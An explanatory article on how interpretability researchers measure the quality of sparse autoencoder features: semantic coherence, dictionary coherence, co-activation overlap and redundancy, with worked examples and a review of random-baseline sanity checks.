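# Coherence, co-activation overlap and redundancy as measures of the quality of learned features

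## What a learned feature is, and what it means for one to be interpretable or redundant

Coherence, co-activation overlap and redundancy are statistics that researchers use to judge the quality of *learned features*, the units into which they break a neural network's internal activity. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network computes its output. The field's standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. A single SAE can yield thousands or even millions of learned features, too many for anyone to read through, and there is no list of correct features to check them against. Researchers therefore rely on statistics that take little compute. These measure whether the inputs that activate a feature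 share a meaning, how similar the features' directions are, how often two features are active at once, and how many features duplicate others.

The word "coherence" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. *Semantic coherence* is how much the inputs or tokens tied to one learned feature share a meaning. *Dictionary coherence* is how similar the features' directions are to one another. Researchers want high semantic coherence and usually want low dictionary coherence.

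### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called its activations. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. In some layers, each number is the output of a single neuron. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so we can't interpret a model just by labelling each neuron with one concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron that responds to Korean text, academic citations, HTTP requests and English dialogue, in a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons.

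Base64 text makes a good test case. Base64 encodes binary data, such as an image, as a string of letters, digits and the signs + and /. The neuron in that model that comes closest to being a base64 neuron also responds to program code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network gives each concept one of these nearly perpendicular directions, the concepts interfere with one another slightly, which is tolerable as long as few are present at once. The Base64 feature would then be a direction that spans many neurons, and each neuron would respond to many concepts.

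*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has no more features than neurons, so they do not prove the superposition hypothesis. A toy case from Bricken and colleagues shows how such neurons can arise. Four equally common kinds of input never occur together, each has its own correct next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model has to guess among three tokens three-quarters of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training lowers loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing in this model is in superposition.

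### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a way of searching for directions that are more legible than neurons. The aim is to write each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

On a token in the middle of a base64 string, the sum might contain one large term for base64 and a handful of smaller terms for whatever else is true of the token. An encoder computes the weights, and a decoder adds up the directions to give a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

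$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_d$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and a learned feature fires on an input when its entry $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is above zero. Each learned feature has two vectors. Its encoder direction, a row of $W_e$, determines when it fires. Its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, a column of $W_d$, is what it adds to the reconstruction. The decoder directions together form the *dictionary*, and their number is the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same pair of equations but omits the subtraction of $\mathbf{b}_d$ and allows other functions in place of ReLU.

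Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss over a set $X$ of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1\Big)$$

The squared error rewards faithful reconstruction. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ, pushes most of them to zero. Without a further constraint, training could lower the penalty without turning any features off, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate. Bricken's team prevented this by fixing each decoder direction at length one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, instead multiplies each feature's penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

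Researchers want a small *L0*, the number of learned features active on one input, usually averaged over many inputs. They cannot train on L0 directly with gradient descent, the standard training procedure, because a count changes only in jumps and so has no useful gradient. A common variant, the top-k SAE, drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each input, so L0 cannot exceed k. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers more than 200 SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the usual range for L0.

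A learned feature's *firing rate* is the fraction of inputs on which it fires, and a feature that never fires is *dead*. In the 4,096-feature dictionary that Bricken's team studied most closely, 168 features fired on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The team left both groups out of its analysis. Anyone who averages a metric over a dictionary must also decide whether to exclude such features, and at what cut-off. Barez and colleagues give a firing rate of 0.01% as an example, but warn that the cut-off should vary with the setting. In one of Bricken's runs, the healthy features, which the team informally reported were nearly all interpretable, had firing rates clustered around 0.001%, so a 0.01% cut-off would have discarded many of them.

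### Interpretable, real, non-redundant

Suppose an SAE learns a feature that fires on base64 text. The feature is interpretable if a person can say what it responds to, real if the model uses it, and non-redundant if no other learned feature does the same thing. Each of these properties needs different evidence, and a feature can have one without another.

Features vary in how interpretable they are, and a feature tends to be less interpretable when it activates weakly. The dictionary with 4,096 features contains one for Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. Bricken and colleagues found that 98% of the tokens that strongly activate this feature are Arabic, compared with 25% of those that barely activate it. Someone who looks only at a feature's top examples may therefore think it is *monosemantic*, responding to only one concept, when it is not.

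An interpretable feature may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned, because an SAE is trained only on the model's activations, not on what the model goes on to do with them. Bricken's team randomly shuffled the weights of its language model, trained an SAE on the shuffled model, and still found many features that each fire on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". These features are easy to label, even though the shuffling had destroyed whatever the model had learned.

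Researchers have to intervene on the model to show that the base64 feature is real. They can *ablate* the feature, which means subtracting its contribution from the activations and letting the model continue, or hold it at a high value and see what the model writes. In the original, unshuffled model, ablating the feature made the expected tokens less likely, and holding it at a high value produced the corresponding behaviour.

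A learned feature needs this test even when its direction is correct. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes SAEs in which a decoder direction matches an *underlying feature*, a direction that the model itself is supposed to use, but the paired encoder almost never makes the learned feature fire. Even with ablation, it is hard to tell whether a feature is real without also checking whether another feature duplicates it. If removing a feature changes nothing, the feature may be idle, or a redundant one may have carried the same information, a possibility that Barez and colleagues raise in their list of tests.

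### Three senses of redundancy

Two learned features, also called latents, may share a direction, a firing pattern or an effect on the model's output. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) defines a similarity measure for each. It proves that the similarity of two latents' directions does not constrain the similarity of their firing patterns, or vice versa, even in an SAE that reconstructs its inputs perfectly.

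Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature with a dictionary of 512 features, three with 4,096, and many more with 16,384. The three have similar decoder directions and all predict plausible base64 tokens, but one fires mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A researcher who compared only their directions might call them duplicates, but would be much less likely to do so after comparing their firing patterns.

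The opposite also occurs. When Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the team, replicated the work, more than half of his learned features fell into a group that fired very rarely. Their encoder directions, but not their decoder directions, were almost identical. On one input, 95% of the group fired together.

Nanda's result bears on an argument in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which recommends decoder similarity as the measure of redundancy. The paper argues that two features with different encoders may still have similar decoders, whereas in an optimal SAE two features with different decoders cannot have identical encoders. Checking the decoders would then also catch features with identical encoders. But this argument assumes an optimal SAE, and Nanda's seems to have fallen well short of that. A better reason to use decoder similarity is that it can be computed from the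 SAE's weights without running any text, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes. The same paper stresses that decoder similarity does not show whether two features are active on the same tokens or whether one changes the other.

Sameness of effect is harder to define, because researchers measure it in more than one way. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* compares the changes that two features cause in the output, input by input. If one fixed matrix maps changes in the activations to changes in the output, this similarity is the product of the similarity of firing and the cosine between the decoder directions after the matrix is applied to them. A cosine cannot exceed one, so the similarity of effect cannot exceed the similarity of firing. The letter and digit features of base64 fire on different tokens, so they would score close to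 zero. Bricken's team instead compared which next tokens each feature makes more likely when it fires. On that measure the two features are nearly the same, except that the digit feature supports a further digit much less strongly. The input-by-input measure is the relevant one for deleting features without loss, while the comparison of predicted tokens may be more useful for counting concepts.

### Automated scores and cheaper substitutes

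In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trusted no metric more than human judgement. One member of the team scored 412 samples of activity from 162 neurons and learned features, without knowing which type each sample came from. On a scale with a maximum of 14, the median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for learned features. However, this method does not scale to a whole dictionary.

The *automated interpretability score* uses language models to interpret features. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, a language model reads passages on which a learned feature fires, with the firing tokens marked, and writes an explanation such as "base64 strings". A judge, also a language model, then receives the explanation and a shuffled set of unmarked passages, some that activate the feature and some from random text. The judge predicts which passages activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy. Bricken's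 team had Claude predict the strength of activation on 540 tokens per feature and took the rank correlation between predictions and true values. Both methods measure how well an English explanation predicts a feature's activation. An exact duplicate of the base64 feature would therefore score as well as the original, and so would a feature that the model being studied doesn't use.

The other difficulty is cost. Bricken's team estimated that simulating 100,000 features in this way on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at the prices of the time. They had hoped to find a purely mathematical criterion and tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together, but it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. Researchers have since turned to statistics of the dictionary and its activations, most of which don't require a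 human or a language model as a judge.

Semantic coherence is a partial exception. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a language model to check whether the five tokens that a feature most promotes express one meaning. For example, "Alaska", "Anchorage" and "Juneau" belong together, but "the", "and" and a full stop do not. Other statistics come with a rule of thumb. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) treats two related features as potentially redundant when more than half of the inputs that activate at least one of them activate both.

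| Metric | What goes in | What comes out | Value that researchers usually want | Inference that they draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic coherence | Inputs or tokens tied to one learned feature | A similarity score, or a judge's yes or no | High | The feature is interpretable, perhaps monosemantic |
| Dictionary coherence | Decoder directions only | Cosine similarities between pairs, as a maximum or an average | Low | The features are distinct from one another |
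| Co-activation overlap | A record of the inputs on which each feature fires | The degree to which two features fire on the same inputs | Low | The features specialise: each handles inputs that the others do not |
| Dictionary redundancy | Similarities of direction, firing or effect, with a cut-off | The number or share of features that have a near-duplicate | Low | The dictionary wastes little of its capacity |

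## Semantic coherence: whether a feature's activating inputs share a meaning

A learned feature that fires on "coffee", "espresso" and "cappuccino" responds to words with clearly related meanings. A semantic coherence score measures how closely related in meaning a feature's activating inputs are, so that researchers can assess every feature in a dictionary.

### Scoring a list of tokens

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* gives a formula that needs only a list of the $k$ tokens most closely tied to a feature. Each token has an embedding $\mathbf{e}_i$, the vector that represents it before any layer of the model has processed it. The score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens in the list:

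$$\mathrm{CosineSim}_k=\binom{k}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)$$

The sum runs over every pair of tokens, and $\binom{k}{2}$ is the number of pairs. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Two variants compare spelling instead of embeddings. Levenshtein similarity uses the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one token into the other:

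$$\mathrm{LevenSim}_k=\binom{k}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\frac{D_{ij}}{L_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the edit distance between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ is the number of characters in the longer of the two. The other variant, string overlap, is $1 - u/k$, where $u$ is the number of distinct strings, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

A feature might have "coffee", "espresso" and "coffin" as its top three tokens. The cosines below are invented for illustration, but the edit distances are real.

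| Pair | Cosine of embeddings | Edit distance | Levenshtein similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, espresso | 0.6 | 7 | 1 − 7/8 = 0.125 |
| coffee, coffin | 0.1 | 2 | 1 − 2/6 = 0.667 |
| espresso, coffin | 0.1 | 8 | 1 − 8/8 = 0 |
| Average | 0.27 | | 0.26 |

The two averages are almost equal, but they come from different pairs. Coffee is similar to espresso in the embeddings and to coffin in spelling. String overlap is zero here because the three strings are all different. For "trust", "Trust" and "TRUST" it would be two-thirds.

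Averaging over pairs can also give a feature with two unrelated meanings as high a score as a feature with one broad meaning. Suppose five of a feature's ten top tokens are variants of "coffee" and five are variants of "court", with a cosine of 0.8 within each group and 0 between them. Twenty of the 45 pairs fall within a group, so the score is 0.36. A real feature in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, has "positive", "favorable" and "triumphant" among its top tokens and scores 0.35.

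The paper finds a feature's top tokens without running any text through the model. Comparing the encoder direction with the token embeddings gives the input tokens that should make the feature fire. Comparing the decoder direction with the model's output matrix gives the tokens that the feature promotes as the next word. This method takes little compute, but neither list records where the feature actually fires, and one list can be coherent when the other is not. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, many features have coherent input tokens and almost none have coherent output tokens, while the reverse is true in the late layers. A feature whose tokens are incoherent on one list may therefore still be interpretable.

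### Where to draw the line

The paper computes 23 statistics of this kind and keeps three: the cosine score, Levenshtein similarity, and the entropy of the feature's effect on its top 100 tokens, which is low when a few tokens dominate. All three vary continuously and have no natural cut-off, so the researchers set each cut-off at that statistic's median in the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. They call a feature semantic if it passes all three cut-offs.

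Averaged over layers, 26% of the features in Gemma-2-9B pass when judged by output tokens. This share falls from 51% to 10% as the cut-offs move from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The ranking of layers changes much less, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 over the same range. The score is therefore useful for comparing layers, but the share of features that pass depends mostly on the cut-offs, which are set by convention.

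The language model Llama-3-70B judged whether each sampled feature's top five tokens express one meaning. Its judgments agreed closely with the scores, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the sample contained only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, so it left out the borderline features, on which a judge and a formula are most likely to differ.

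The researchers also ablated semantic features and measured the change in the model's score for each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with at most 0.13 for a non-semantic feature that fired at the same position. This comparison favours the semantic features, because the researchers chose a token that the semantic feature promotes and measured that feature at its peak activation, while the other feature only had to be active. A measure over the whole vocabulary removes the advantage from the choice of token and still shows a large gap. The researchers matched the lengths of the two decoder directions, but a feature's contribution is its direction times its activation, so part of the remaining gap may reflect how strongly each feature fired.

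Researchers have faced the same problem with topic models, which sort documents into topics, each represented by a ranked list of words. The usual coherence score measures how often a topic's top words occur together in a reference collection of text. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, added an unrelated word to each list and asked people to find it, which is easy only if the other words belong together. They found that models that predicted unseen documents better could have less meaningful topics. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) compared automated coherence scores with human judgements and found cases where one model had the best automated score but people did not judge it better than the others. This is a reason to be cautious about a coherence score for learned features if it has been checked at scale mainly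 against another language model.

### Written explanations and the strongest examples

The automated interpretability score, in which a judge uses a written explanation to predict where a feature fires, is a more demanding test than token similarity. It can also detect shared meanings that aren't apparent from the tokens alone. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on a misspelled variable name, a division by zero and an invalid argument to a function, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. The tokens have little in common, so the similarity of their embeddings would probably be low, even though "errors in code" describes the feature well.

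Conversely, similar tokens need not share a meaning. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, one Gemma-2-9B feature that passes all three tests has the top tokens "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh", "EXC" and "eks". These tokens are similar in sound and spelling but share no obvious concept.

Token lists and written explanations tend to be based on a feature's strongest activations, so they can miss that a feature becomes less specific when it activates weakly, as Bricken and colleagues found with their Arabic feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* looked for the same loss of specificity in four features for more abstract concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge and transit infrastructure. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (the text is unrelated to the feature's description) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations fitted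 the descriptions very well, but the ratings fell as activation weakened. For example, the bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

Possible explanations are that the model uses a feature's strength to represent its confidence, that the SAE separated the features imperfectly, or that the description is slightly wrong. The Anthropic researchers point out that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. Their influence is a good reason to give strong activations more weight in a coherence score, but it doesn't make a feature monosemantic. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so typical features may well be less coherent.

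Some features are much less coherent. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to replicate Anthropic's findings on Llama 3.1, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. They found that one feature, which an automated pipeline had described as mentions of climate change and its impacts, fires on 97% of all tokens.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions distinguish related features. One layer has five features whose descriptions mention coffee, including one about cafés and coffee culture and another about drinks, particularly wine and coffee. For each description, the researchers chose ten fitting terms, such as "Urban roast bar" for the café feature and "Pinot Noir" for the drinks feature, and measured how strongly all five features responded to them. If the descriptions were accurate, each set of terms should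 have produced the strongest response in its own feature. After rescaling, this happened for only two of the five sets, compared with one expected by chance.

This test is small, and its results are biased against at least one feature because it presents terms without context. The drinks feature fires mainly after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank". It does not fire on "coffee" alone but fires on "cup of poison", so its description would be misleading even if the test included context.

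The coffins in the title refer to a feature in a later layer that was described as "references to coffee" but fires on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature's effect on the output matched the inputs that activate it, but the description was wrong about both.

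An automated interpretability score could easily be high despite these errors. The judge has to separate passages that activate a feature from passages of random text, few of which mention coffee. Any of the five coffee descriptions could therefore score well for any of the five features. The "coff" feature will also lose few points if coffins are much rarer than coffee in the test passages. Negative examples that resemble the positive ones, such as passages on which a related feature fires, would better test whether a description is specific.

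### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A high score is informative only if a feature that has learned nothing would get a lower one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three kinds of partly random SAE to test this:

- In the *frozen decoder* SAE, the decoder directions are random and stay fixed, while training adjusts the encoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder* SAE, each decoder direction starts at random and can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
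- In the *frozen encoder* SAE, the encoder directions are random and stay fixed, while training adjusts the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these SAEs and ordinary ones on 500 million tokens of web text, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 features for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The main experiments used two popular designs: BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs instead of a fixed number per input, and JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each feature.

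An observation about ordinary training motivated the soft-frozen baseline. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to where they had started. The researchers suspected that SAEs might do well on standard metrics without finding meaningful directions.

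The researchers compared the SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, they computed the automated score for 200 features. They based each feature's description on up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly, then tested the description on 100 other passages, half of which activated the feature at varying strengths. For sparse probing, they looked for the single feature that best predicted a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. For causal editing, they swapped feature values between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checked whether the model then located Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

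In the headline results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the partly random SAEs score close to the fully trained SAE: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for causal editing. But the partly random scores come from two different baselines, the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and editing and the frozen decoder for probing. The body of the paper gives the interpretability score as 0.88, and that score comes from a single training run.

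In the fuller results for the same layer, no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The third column gives the largest possible length of the learned part of a decoder direction, where the whole direction has length one.

| SAE | Minimum cosine with random start | Learned part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | none | unrestricted | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
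| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | none | unrestricted | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because training can still change its directions. A decoder direction can take the form $\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{r}$ is its random start and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$. Since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, this direction has length one and satisfies the constraint for every such $\mathbf{u}$.

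Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any of the 73,728 starting directions is within reach of a given underlying feature, meaning at a cosine of 0.8 or more. A soft-frozen decoder will therefore almost never contain the exact direction of an underlying feature, but it can still come much closer than chance. Because a random start is nearly perpendicular to any given underlying feature, training can point $\mathbf{u}$ almost exactly at that feature, which gives $\mathbf{d}$ a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a cosine of around 0.02.

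The table suggests that this learned part matters for causal editing. The score falls from 0.73 to 0.68 as the constraint tightens, a change small enough to be noise, and then to 0.55 when the decoder is fully frozen. The editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Above that baseline, the frozen decoder keeps only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage.

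The same floor explains why we learn little from editing in the other two settings, layer 19 of Gemma and the Llama model. Even fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53 there, so the frozen SAEs' score of about 0.49 is weak evidence that they edit nearly as well.

The case against sparse probing is stronger. Its score doesn't depend in any obvious way on the learned part of the decoder, and the fully frozen decoder does better than all the soft-frozen ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary is enough to inflate the score, since some of its tens of thousands of features will track a concept by chance. But the result varies by layer. In layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.81 and the frozen decoder 0.73.

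Across all models, designs and baselines, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It was better at reconstruction in all 30. The baselines therefore do not generally match the fully trained SAE, although the gaps are often smaller than one would expect if the metrics depended on finding the right directions.

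### Which baseline tests semantic coherence?

For semantic coherence, the most important difference between the baselines is which half of the SAE they freeze, because the encoder determines which inputs a feature fires on. Both frozen-decoder baselines train their encoders freely, so their features can learn to fire on, say, words for measurements and quantities, even though what they add to the reconstruction is mostly or entirely random. The soft-frozen score of 0.87 therefore shows that a feature can have a clear meaning on the input side while its decoder direction is far from that of any underlying feature. It doesn't show that features with random firing patterns look interpretable.

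The frozen encoder is the better control, and its scores are much lower. Only about 30% of its features score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averages 0.90 and guessing would give 0.5. Most of a trained SAE's interpretability therefore depends on learning which inputs should activate each feature. Still, 30% is a lot for untrained directions. A likely reason is that the model's activations are organised by meaning, so inputs far along almost any direction have something in common.

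Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with entirely random ones on CLIP, a model that processes images. For rare features, they looked at images that produced activations of different strengths, from the maximum down to the 25th percentile. Some trained features in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous. They judged the images by eye and gave no scores, but they examined weak activations as well as strong ones, which most coherence measures do not.

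### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the underlying features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each data point by adding about 20 of them with random weights. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted an underlying feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8 with it.

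When all the underlying features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which arrange their features in nested groups) recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200.

In a more realistic version, some features were many thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

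The distribution of frequencies that the researchers used partly reconciles these figures, because the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all activity. An SAE that learned only those features would have most of what it needs to reconstruct the data well. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the rare features.

The experiment is an imperfect model of real SAEs. Its features fire independently, unlike those in real SAEs, and more of them are active relative to the number of dimensions (one for every five, compared with about one for every 14 in the Gemma SAEs). The top-k design's advantage also did not appear on real activations, where its partly random versions again came close to the fully trained one.

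The artificial features have no meanings, so the test provides no direct evidence about semantic coherence. But it does weaken the common inference that a feature with a clear meaning must correspond to a direction the model uses. Even with ideal settings and simple data, most designs learned directions that reconstruct well but match almost nothing in the data.

### Randomising the model instead

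A coherence score can also be high because the text itself is organised, regardless of what the model has learned. Researchers can test this by training an ordinary SAE on a language model with random weights. Bricken and colleagues ran a version of this test by shuffling their model's weights, and still found many features that each fire on a single token. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states the more general conclusion in its title (transformers are the type of network behind current language models). Korznikov and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that SAEs find features even without learned structure.

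A model with random weights still maps the word "file" to the same initial vector every time, so its activations on that word will tend to be similar, and an SAE can learn a feature for them. That feature's inputs all share a meaning. Such features can especially easily satisfy a score based on token similarity, because the score is high for features that fire on one word and its variants. A feature like the one for errors in code, which fires on very different tokens for a common reason, would be harder to get from a random model, but token similarity misses features of that kind.

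Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three frozen baselines on the same data and report the gap for each metric separately. For semantic coherence, the gap between the new SAE and the frozen-encoder baseline shows how much of the coherence comes from learning when features should activate. Comparing with a randomly weighted model also shows how much comes from the text alone.

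## Dictionary coherence: how similar the feature directions are

Dictionary coherence, unlike semantic coherence, depends only on the decoder directions. The argument for keeping it low comes from sparse coding, an older field that studies how to write a signal as a sum of a few dictionary entries. If two directions are nearly the same, an activation vector that seems to contain one could almost as well contain the other, so the choice between them is partly arbitrary.

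### Four summaries of the same cosines

A dictionary with $n$ directions has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of directions. For 65,536 directions, that is over two billion pairs, so any usable measure has to summarise them. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine between directions $i$ and $j$.

- *Mutual coherence* is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions: $\mu=\max_{i\neq j}|c_{ij}|$.
- *Mean squared coherence* is the average of the squared cosines over all pairs: $\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}c_{ij}^2$.
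- *Mean maximum cosine similarity* takes each direction's cosine with its closest neighbour and averages over directions: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\max_{j\neq i}|c_{ij}|$.
- The *share of pairs above a threshold* is the fraction of pairs with $|c_{ij}|>\tau$, for some chosen $\tau$ such as 0.7.

The maximum and mean pairwise cosine can rank two dictionaries differently even when each has only three directions. In dictionary A, two directions have a cosine of 0.8 and the third is perpendicular to both. In dictionary B, all three pairs have a cosine of 0.6. Dictionary A has the higher maximum (0.8 versus 0.6), but dictionary B has the higher mean (0.6 versus about 0.27).

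| Measure | Dictionary A | Dictionary B | Lower (better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual coherence | 0.80 | 0.60 | B |
| Mean squared coherence | 0.21 | 0.36 | A |
| Mean maximum cosine similarity | 0.53 | 0.60 | A |
| Share of pairs above 0.7 | 1/3 | 0 | B |
| Share of pairs above 0.5 | 1/3 | 1 | A |

Dictionary A scores worse on mutual coherence because of its one close pair, but B scores worse on the two averages because its directions are moderately crowded everywhere. Either dictionary can score better on the share of pairs, depending on the threshold.

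Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, citing earlier work, that SAEs whose activations cannot be negative often learn a direction and its near-opposite as two separate features. Because mutual coherence uses the absolute value, it is close to 1 for such a pair, as it is for a pair of duplicates, even though the two features have opposite effects on the reconstruction. A measure that keeps the sign would not count them as similar.

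Mean squared coherence measures how much changing one feature interferes with reading the others. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) consider raising feature $j$'s activation by $\delta$ to change what the model does. If we then read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, the reading of every other feature $k$ shifts by $\delta c_{jk}$. The sum of these squared shifts, averaged over $j$, is $\delta^2(n-1)$ times the mean squared coherence. Miller and colleagues use this quantity to bound the unwanted change in the model's output. The bound assumes a purely linear reading. An encoder with thresholds can do better because a negative bias removes small positive interference, although it also shrinks the true activations, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural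 Networks*.

### When an activation has only one sparse explanation

Mutual coherence has a different justification, which concerns the *code*: the set of features active on an input, together with their activations. Suppose three directions of length one lie in a plane, with $\mathbf{d}_2=\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_3$. Every pair then has an absolute cosine of 0.5, and

$$\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2=2\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_3$$

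The code on the left has features 1 and 2 active, and the code on the right has features 1 and 3 active, all with positive activations. The two codes give exactly the same vector and have the same number of active features, so we can't use reconstruction error or sparsity to determine which is correct.

A classical theorem rules out such ties when mutual coherence is low enough. If a code has $k$ active features and

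$$k<\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

then no other code with $k$ or fewer active features gives the same vector, so this code is the unique sparsest one. With $\mu=0.5$ the right-hand side is 1.5, so the theorem covers only codes with a single active feature, and the example shows that two can indeed be too many.

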